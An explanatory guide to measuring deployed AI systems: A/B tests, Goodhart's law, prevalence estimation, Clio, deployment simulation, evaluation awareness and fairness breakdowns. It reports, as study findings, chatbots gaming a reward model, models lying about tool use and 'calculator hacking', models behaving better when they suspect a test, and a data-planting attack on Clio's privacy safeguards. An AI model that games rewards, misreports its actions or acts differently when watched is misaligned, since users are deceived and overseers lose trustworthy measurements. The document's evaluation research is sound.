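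Their final Copilot test shows how hard it can be to interpret a finished experiment. Users of the new version dismissed 10% fewer suggestions, with a p-value of 0.045, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4.5% of the time. But the team examined 12 metrics. If 12 independent metrics had no real differences, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed the 5% threshold. Under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of metrics, the improvement in speed was still significant but the drop in dismissals was not. The team also selected this version using the same results it reported, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

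A guardrail that shows no significant harm can also be misleading. Retained characters after 30 seconds fell by 3.3%, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.9% to a gain of 2.4%, so the experiment could not rule out a substantial loss. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result does not show that two versions are equal, and they delay releases when the uncertainty is too great. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and allow a release only if the interval rules out a larger one.

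An A/B test measures the effect of whatever differs between the versions being compared, which may not be the model. When the team tested the new Copilot model on its own, users dismissed 12% more suggestions. The 10% reduction came when the team combined the same model with four changes to the editing software.

Some companies hope to replace the users in such tests with language models, which would be faster and cheaper. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that a test on simulated users is valid only if certain assumptions hold, whereas the design of a randomised test on people makes it valid. These assumptions are hardest to justify where simulated users would be most useful.

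### Releasing to a few users first

An A/B test exposes real people to a version that may be broken, so teams often run other tests first. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The team starts with a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes live requests but users never see its answers. The team then runs a canary release and compares the new version's quality, speed and cost with the old one's. Finally, the A/B test measures the effect on the business.

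The design tool's team gave each arm 1% of users for four days, then 10%. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests releasing to 5–10% of traffic, watching response times, errors and feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old version if results worsen. This may require restoring other parts of the system besides the model. If the shop rebuilt its help-page search for the new version, it needs to restore the old search too.

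A canary release of this size can detect a crash but not a modest loss of quality. The shop handles 10,000 conversations a week, so 5% of its traffic over two days is about 140 conversations. The success rate would have to fall by about nine percentage points for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Drift complicates these comparisons. If the shop compares this week's new version with last week's old one, a product recall could look like a fault in the software. Running both versions at the same time avoids this, because the recall affects both. Even then, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, a team may have trained the new version on the same corrupted data that prompted the update.

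If offline scores predicted live results well, teams would test fewer bad versions on users. Gong and colleagues compared the scores of 20 candidate versions of Copilot on five offline tests with the results of live experiments. None of the correlations they show was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Versions that scored higher on one test tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, perhaps because they made more suggestions.

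### A fault that disappears in the average

Suppose a chatbot normally succeeds in 80% of requests. A new version contains a fault that cuts success to 40%, but only in 1% of requests, perhaps those from one old version of the app. The overall rate becomes:

0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 79.6%

Success has halved for the affected users, but the overall metric has fallen by only 0.4 points. An A/B test would need about 158,000 requests per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, by the formula in step 3. The kettle shop has 5,000 conversations per arm each week, so the test would take almost 32 weeks. By then about 630 extra conversations would have failed.

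If someone suspects the old app, testing it requires little data. Distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 80% takes about 20 requests per group, although the formula is only a rough guide for samples this small. The new version would receive that many requests from the old app within three days.

The dilution gets worse as the affected group gets smaller. If the fault affected 0.5% of requests instead of 1%, the A/B test would need about 630,000 requests per arm, four times as many. The direct comparison would still need only 20 requests per group, though the shop would have to wait twice as long to collect them. But the direct comparison depends on someone thinking to compare the old app with the rest.

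Overall metrics missed a fault in an early Copilot model, which wrote the right code but inserted it one or a few lines from where it belonged. Staff noticed the fault while using the product, but neither the offline tests nor the A/B experiments had detected it. Gong and colleagues don't report how often it happened, so dilution may not explain why the metrics missed it. Users may also have accepted the code and moved it themselves, which would have counted as a success in the acceptance figures. In response, the Copilot team collected 19 test cases of important behaviour and known failures, and checked later models against them.

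### What a composite score hides

A composite score combines several metrics into one number. Suppose the shop averages the share of tasks completed with the share of replies that arrive within five seconds. The old chatbot scores 82% and 70%, an average of 76%. A new one scores 74% and 80%, an average of 77%. The composite has improved, although the new chatbot completes eight fewer tasks in every hundred.

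The equal weights count one more fast reply as much as one more solved problem, even if nobody at the shop thinks they matter equally. Hutchinson and colleagues object that such scores treat very different benefits and harms as amounts on a single scale. A mistaken refund and a dangerous answer about a faulty kettle don't obviously belong on the same scale.

A simple total can hide a similar trade-off. In the final Copilot test, users dismissed more of the suggestions that appear as changes to existing code, but total dismissals per user fell because dismissals of the grey text that completes a line dropped by a larger amount.

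### When the metric becomes the target

Developers choose a metric because it usually correlates with something they want. Once they optimise the system for the metric, the score may improve even if the thing they wanted does not. This is known as Goodhart's law.

Han and colleagues observed this with the heart reactions that users can give to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so the team trained a reward model, which scores replies, to predict which ones would. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimised for hearts, the predicted and actual changes in heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95, which made the predictions look like an excellent metric.

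The team then trained new versions to earn high scores from the reward model. The most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score from a separate model fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user did not want to leave. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one, and the optimised model had learned to imitate those endings.

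The correlation of 0.95 was real, but it came from models that had not been trained to exploit the score, so it could not show what would happen once a model was trained to do so.

Meta's chat characters had a similar failure. For version 12, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. In the A/B test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The new replies had won only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from internal testing, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a sign that a model has learned to raise its reward-model score instead of giving users better replies. That limit is only a rough guide because it is based on so few releases.

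The A/B test caught version 12 because it measured people's behaviour rather than the reward model's predictions. But engagement was also the project's goal, and a team that keeps whichever versions raise engagement is optimising for it too. Its A/B tests can't show whether people benefit from chatting more. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o despite good A/B results.

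## Measuring how often a behaviour occurs in real conversations

The kettle shop's chatbot might sometimes promise a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. Customers would enjoy these conversations, so ratings and completion figures could rise even though the shop won't honour the promises. To find out how often this happens, someone has to check the conversations and estimate the behaviour's prevalence, the share of real conversations or replies in which it occurs.

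The shop first draws a random sample of conversations, because using only those that led to complaints would overstate the rate. Someone then writes a definition that two readers would usually apply in the same way. This is hard because readers might disagree about, for example, whether "you should be able to get your money back" is a promise. An automated grader applies the definition to the whole sample, and people read part of it to see where the grader goes wrong. The shop then reports the rate with its confidence interval, the definition, and any traffic that the sample left out.

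In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues followed much the same steps for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, such as inventing a tool's results or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. They finalised each grader's instructions before measuring, so that differences in the rate between models couldn't come from changes to the instructions.

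### Counting replies or conversations

Suppose the shop samples 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them the chatbot replies twice, and in the other 100 it replies 22 times, which makes 4,000 replies. It makes 40 forbidden promises, two in each of 20 long conversations. The shop could report any of these figures:

- 2% of conversations contain a forbidden promise (20 / 1,000).
- 1% of replies contain one (40 / 4,000).
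- If the shop grades one randomly chosen reply from each conversation, it will find a promise in about 0.18% of them, because it will usually pick a harmless reply even from a bad conversation.

All three figures are correct, but a manager who read the last one as the share of customers affected would understate the problem elevenfold.

Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random and graded only the reply to each, so they report rates per 100,000 replies. These rates look smaller than rates per conversation would. If conversations averaged ten replies, a behaviour found in 35 of every 100,000 replies could affect as many as 350 of every 100,000 conversations.

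### When the grader is wrong

Suppose that 0.1% of the shop's conversations really contain a forbidden promise. The grader flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden promise | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No forbidden promise | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
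| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is about 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations contain a forbidden promise. Harmless conversations are so common that false alarms in 1% of them far outnumber the real cases.

If the shop knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

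Here this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and for a rare behaviour the specificity matters most. If the shop assumed a specificity of 99.1% when it was really 99%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If it assumed 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative. An error in the sensitivity matters less. Using 80% instead of 90% gives a corrected rate of 0.11%. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, staff would have to read about 150,000 harmless conversations, more than the grader processed.

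Reading only flagged conversations takes much less work. Staff could read a random 200 of the 1,089 and find that about 8% actually contain the behaviour. Multiplying the measured rate by that share and dividing by the sensitivity also gives 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.05 percentage points either way, if the sensitivity is right.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because the ten missed promises are among 98,911 conversations that nobody has a reason to read. Teams can test a grader on cases that people have already found, but those may be easier to detect. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a monitor for cheating by models under test in this way. AISI treats the cheating rates it measures with the monitor as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

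False alarms also make changes harder to see. If the true rate of forbidden promises doubled to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%.

OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false alarms than the shop's. They flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, so at most 4.6 per 100,000 were flagged wrongly. But the low count doesn't establish how many of those flags were right, and Williams and colleagues report the graders' results without correcting them for errors.

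### What a sample with no cases can rule out

A shop that finds no forbidden promises in its sample can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% limit is about 3/n. With no cases in 1,000 conversations, the limit is 0.3%, or 30 forbidden promises in the shop's 10,000 weekly conversations.

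A team can use the same arithmetic to decide how large a sample it needs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a behaviour if the behaviour's true rate is roughly 0.003%.

The 3/n rule assumes the reader or grader would recognise every case, which is optimistic when nobody has yet defined the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed only that their automated audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. That limit is nearly seven times the one 3/n would give.

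Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare but disastrous failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers have to look for such failures with tests designed to provoke them.

### How Clio groups conversations

A grader only counts behaviours that someone has thought to define. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody was looking for, without having staff read users' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

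1. A Claude model reads each conversation and extracts attributes, which the paper calls facets, such as the task or the language. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary code works out simple facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters.
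3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A Claude model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. Another check by a model removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters into broader and narrower topics, which analysts can browse on a map.

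The method costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, and banned them. The pattern was not visible in individual conversations.

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result supports Clio's figures on what people talk about, such as the finding that web and mobile app development made up over 10% of a million Claude conversations. It supports claims about how Claude behaves or how users feel much less, because the 2024 paper didn't validate Clio's measurements of either.

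Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) strongly advises against using clusters of conversations to measure how common a behaviour is. Claude will answer whatever question a researcher asks about a conversation, so if asked what Claude did wrong, it will find a fault in every conversation unless the researcher gives it the option of answering "nothing notable". The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster in which Claude merely agreed with users may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Cluster sizes are unstable too, since two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the clusters to understand what each category contains.

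### Private details and what it costs to protect them

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the published results. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards applied one after another. When they checked a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

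Nobody tried to defeat the safeguards in that check. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to defeat them on their own copy of Clio, using public chats and 100 invented medical conversations. Their attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations that are likely to be clustered with the patient's and to make the cluster's summary reveal the illness.

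In a dataset of 1,000 chats, the attacker identified the illness in 39% of cases when Claude models ran Clio and 81% when Qwen models did. An educated guess from the same facts, without Clio's output, was right in 22% of cases. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but such checks missed major leaks when the researchers evaluated them separately.

Larger datasets protected patients much better. In another test, the attacker knew five symptoms and named an illness only when a summary revealed one. With Claude models, the attack exposed 26% of patients when the dataset had 1,000 chats and 2% when it had 100,000, and every illness the attacker named was correct. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few patients is a serious breach.

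Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced that three outside research groups had each used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish, and they failed.

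Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know the sampling period in advance, and the conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and get past automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design early enough to plant conversations.

The Imperial College audit doesn't settle this disagreement, because the auditors worked from existing clusters and couldn't plant anything. The experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice, because the patient's conversation was always in the dataset. If a study sampled one conversation in 100, it would miss any particular conversation 99% of the time, and an attacker would have to plant about 5,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. Anthropic therefore has a good argument that an attack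 on a chosen person would usually fail, but not that it would always fail.

The obvious defence is to require larger clusters, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially. Larger minimums make rare behaviour harder to study. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a minimum of 50 per cluster hides any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 20 of every 100,000. Ten of the 20 misbehaviours that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4 were rarer than that, although OpenAI counted replies instead of conversations.

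Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to check. It had the outside researchers try their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people in WildChat use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one question from the University of Oxford's results because it suspected the wording was at fault.

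### Replaying old conversations with a new model

These methods measure a behaviour after users have encountered it. OpenAI tries to estimate prevalence before release with what it calls deployment simulation. The team takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Graders label the new replies, and the share that shows a given behaviour is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

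The simulation covers a single reply, so it can't capture how a user would have reacted to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with Thinking models in the GPT-5 series. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and any use by OpenAI employees or through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API or the programming tool Codex. The results therefore don't cover uses such as a law firm uploading contracts for review.

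OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The team compared the simulation with these prompts on nine kinds of prohibited content across three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six errors involved extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

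A forecaster can also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better overall on the team's main statistical measure. It was closer in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a team can't rely on the simulation only for those.

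Some of the individual forecasts were excellent and others were badly wrong. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

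In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21. Yet the same method would have caught the behaviour before it first reached users with GPT-5.1, according to a later audit of simulated replies. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

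To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation should reproduce the real rates, but large errors remained. Most of the worst errors therefore came from differences between the simulation's software and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. It has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the simulation and the live product generated replies.

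OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the GPT-5 series and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the team filed them before seeing the results. The team filed its first forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and filed new ones on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

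The real rates used to check the estimates also change over time. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. A team that measures prevalence in a single week may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of a new model.

Agents are harder to simulate because the files and websites they act on have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model could damage live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 of its employees' Codex sessions. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Without these resources,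 the figure was 11.6%.

### Can outsiders do the same with public chats?

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

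The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change between versions.

Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat produced errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, than for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they offer few opportunities for such failures.

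Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' test, the average error for misaligned behaviour was 2.5-fold with that reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A model that behaves better under test will misbehave more often in use than its results suggest. Many tests are easy to recognise because they contain exam-style questions or ask for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations should arouse less suspicion because real people wrote them for their own purposes.

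Williams and colleagues compared real, simulated and test conversations with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
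|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. As the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

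Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test did not significantly change its results. Also telling it what the test measured changed them substantially, in one direction if the description was right and in the other if it was wrong.

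A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), seems to conflict with this. When the blogger peralice added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%. The previous version's cheating barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the added line also hinted at what the test was for, so the result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation.

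Starting a test with the opening of a real conversation makes it harder for a model to recognise the test, but doesn't help a grader see what the model intended. OpenAI's graders read the model's reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If models put less of their real reasoning into words, the measured rate of deception could fall even if they deceive users just as often.

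## Choosing groups and calculating results for each

A behaviour that is rare overall may still be common for some users. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program got 12.1% of the faces wrong. Its error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for people with darker skin, but 34.7% for women with darker skin. It was 0.3% for men with lighter skin.

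Separate breakdowns by gender and by skin tone would have understated how badly the program did for women with darker skin. These women made up only 7.4% of one standard photo collection and 4.4% of another, according to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021). Buolamwini and Gebru instead used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The three companies later reduced the gaps, and one eventually stopped developing face software.

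Researchers have since found gaps in other kinds of AI. Speech recognition from five companies made many more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones, and six programs that identify household objects did worse on photographs from poorer countries. Chatbots are harder to check because there is often no answer key for their replies. OpenAI looks for differences in how its models reply to users with typically male and female names, and was still running this test in July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6.

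### Decisions to make before calculating anything

Barocas and colleagues describe the choices behind a group breakdown, beginning with its purpose. A team can explore by trying many groups and metrics, but if it wants firm evidence, it has to state its hypothesis in advance and account for everything else that might affect the results. This is so difficult that Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known group breakdowns exploratory.

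The team then has to choose its groups, which can be social categories such as race or observable properties such as skin tone. Social categories matter because society already disadvantages some of these groups, but people disagree about their boundaries, and someone has to assign each person to a group. Using skin tone avoids part of this difficulty, but a difference in results between skin tones does not directly establish a difference between races.

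The choice of data affects which groups a team can study at all:

| Data | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has few people from small groups, and no group labels |
| Data copied from the web | The team can pick sources that cover each group | Someone usually has to guess people's groups, and few people have consented |
| Records from the live system | They reflect real users and conditions | They may lack labels, and some groups may be tiny |
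| New data from recruited participants | The team can ask people about themselves and recruit enough of each group | Slow and expensive |

Live records can also omit people the system failed at the first step. A program that identifies faces depends on another program to detect them, so a test on detected faces leaves out everyone the detector missed. The kettle shop's success rates likewise leave out customers who couldn't open the chat window.

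The choice of metric can make the same gap look large or small. If a face-recognition system fails to recognise 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap is only nine percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to encounter the failure. The corresponding success rates are 99% and 90%, and readers tend to see little difference between numbers close to 100.

Finally, the team decides how to show uncertainty and what to publish. When the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, it published its data, methods and code, which allowed other researchers to challenge ProPublica's conclusions. Buolamwini and Gebru shared their photographs only with non-commercial researchers, to limit misuse. A company that wanted to repeat their test on its own software therefore had to assemble a similar collection.

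### Where teams get stuck

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) guided teams through these decisions. They spoke to 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams' products included chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. Seven of the teams also attended two workshops to plan a group breakdown of their own product.

Most teams had no standard metric to break down by group. One text-prediction team usually counted how many suggestions people accepted, but its manager objected that "usage is not a success metric". If one group accepts fewer suggestions, the suggestions may be worse for that group, or its members may prefer to type.

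On the fraud-detection team, fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side did not want to label almost every client a fraudster. A participant said the disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the business side, and nobody had consulted the people whose payments the model might wrongly block.

Participants wanted advice from the people affected, or from experts, about which groups were most at risk. They rarely had a way to get it, so they relied on their own experience. When they had to rank the groups, they considered how severe the harm might be, but also how easily they could get data or fix the problem, whether a failure might make headlines, and which markets mattered most to the company. One participant mentioned British English as something the team could fix quickly. Madaio and colleagues point out that speakers of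 British English are unlikely to be among the worst served.

The biggest practical problem was getting data. Privacy rules kept several teams from collecting users' age, race or gender, so they considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs. One participant pointed out that this data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us". Several participants wanted their company to provide a common list of groups and a central store of test data.

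These teams were probably more interested in fairness than most, because Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards on the subject. A researcher also led their sessions. Even so, none of the teams discussed the plan in the two to six weeks between the first and second workshops.

### When nobody knows which group a user belongs to

Suppose the kettle shop wants to know whether its chatbot serves older customers worse than younger ones. It could ask customers their age, guess it, or settle for a breakdown that needs no personal data.

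Asking customers is usually the most accurate method for those who answer, and official documents may be wrong about some attributes, such as gender identity. But many customers will skip the question, and those who answer may differ from the rest. If patient customers are more likely both to fill in the form and to persist until the chatbot helps them, the shop will overestimate its success rate. The shop will also hold a list of customers' ages that could leak or be misused. Barocas and colleagues warn that for some groups the existence of such a dataset can itself be harmful, and that members may not want the evaluation at all.

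The shop could instead guess age from first names, since some names were popular in particular decades. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the chatbot succeeds with 85% of younger customers and 65% of older ones. If 90% of the customers labelled younger really are younger, and 70% of those labelled older really are older, the shop will calculate:

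- "younger": 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 65% = 83%
- "older": 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 85% = 71%

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The shop could correct for this if it knew how often its guesses were wrong, but only if wrongly labelled customers get similar results to the rest of their true group. A guess based on location also describes the customer's neighbourhood rather than the customer. Guessing takes away some privacy even though nobody asks people anything, because the company assigns them a label they may never see or be able to correct.

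Companies sometimes act on such guesses as well as using them for measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to that model's safety report, describes stricter rules for users the company believes may be under 18, and separate tests of whether the models follow those rules. The tests measure how the models treat a user already identified as a teenager, but not how many teenagers the company mistakes for adults.

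Comparing slices already in the logs, as the shop did with English and Polish, intrudes least on customers' privacy. However, it can't show whether older English speakers fare worse than younger ones. It also carries some privacy risk, because a slice defined by several properties, such as Polish messages from one old phone model on a Sunday, may contain only one customer.

### How ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's name

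Researchers who lack group data can change the group signal themselves. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this with names at OpenAI. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because it had stored the name after the user mentioned it.

The team took the opening messages of real chats and generated several new replies to each, changing only the stored name. GPT-4o, a language model, then compared the replies without being told which name had produced which reply, and judged whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The study covered 1.1 million prompts and reported results for 66 common tasks. The researchers received overall patterns from GPT-4o without seeing the private chats, and people checked its judgements on public chats.

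OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, published on October 15, 2024, reports no difference in the overall quality of the answers. GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases, rising to about 1% in some areas with older models. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks with long replies, especially "Write a story". OpenAI also states that less than 1% of the differences caused by names were harmful. This is a share of the replies that differed, so it measures something different from the 0.1% figure.

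GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. It also found fewer racial stereotypes, perhaps partly because it missed some.

Eloundou and colleagues isolated the effect of a name by keeping each message the same. But real users with different names may also ask about different things or write in different dialects. The method's main limitation is that it could not detect worse answers to people who write differently. The study also focused on English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

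OpenAI still uses a harder version of the test, with more than 600 prompts chosen because an older model, GPT-4o mini, had often given biased replies to them. The company considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the measured difference between male and female names by ten to estimate the difference in normal use. In April 2026, OpenAI published these estimates:

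| Model | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so the figures don't establish a trend. The 0.0112 figure can't be reliably compared with the average rate from 2024 because the prompts and the calculation have changed. Taken literally, it means a difference of about 1.1 percentage points, roughly ten times the 2024 rate. Dividing by ten is a crude adjustment, because prompts that were ten times as hard for GPT-4o mini may not be ten times as hard for GPT-5.5.

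### What a fairness toolkit calculates

When a team has group labels, software can calculate the results for each group. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that began at Microsoft, takes the correct answers, the model's decisions and each person's group. It calculates the team's chosen metrics for everyone together and for each group, then the difference and ratio between the highest and lowest group results.

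Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 refund claims the shop's fraud model scored were in English and 200 in Polish:

| Metric | English | Polish | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 92.0% | 6.3 | 0.94 |
| Recall (frauds caught) | 85% (34 of 40) | 60% (6 of 10) | 25 | 0.71 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1.1% (8 of 760) | 6.3% (12 of 190) | 5.3 | 0.17 |
| All claims flagged | 5.3% (42 of 800) | 9.0% (18 of 200) | 3.8 | 0.58 |

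Honest customers who write in Polish are six times as likely to have their claims flagged, although the accuracy figures are fairly similar. Fairlearn calls the difference in the last row the demographic parity difference. It calls the larger of the gaps in recall and in the share of honest claims flagged, here 25 points, the equalized odds difference.

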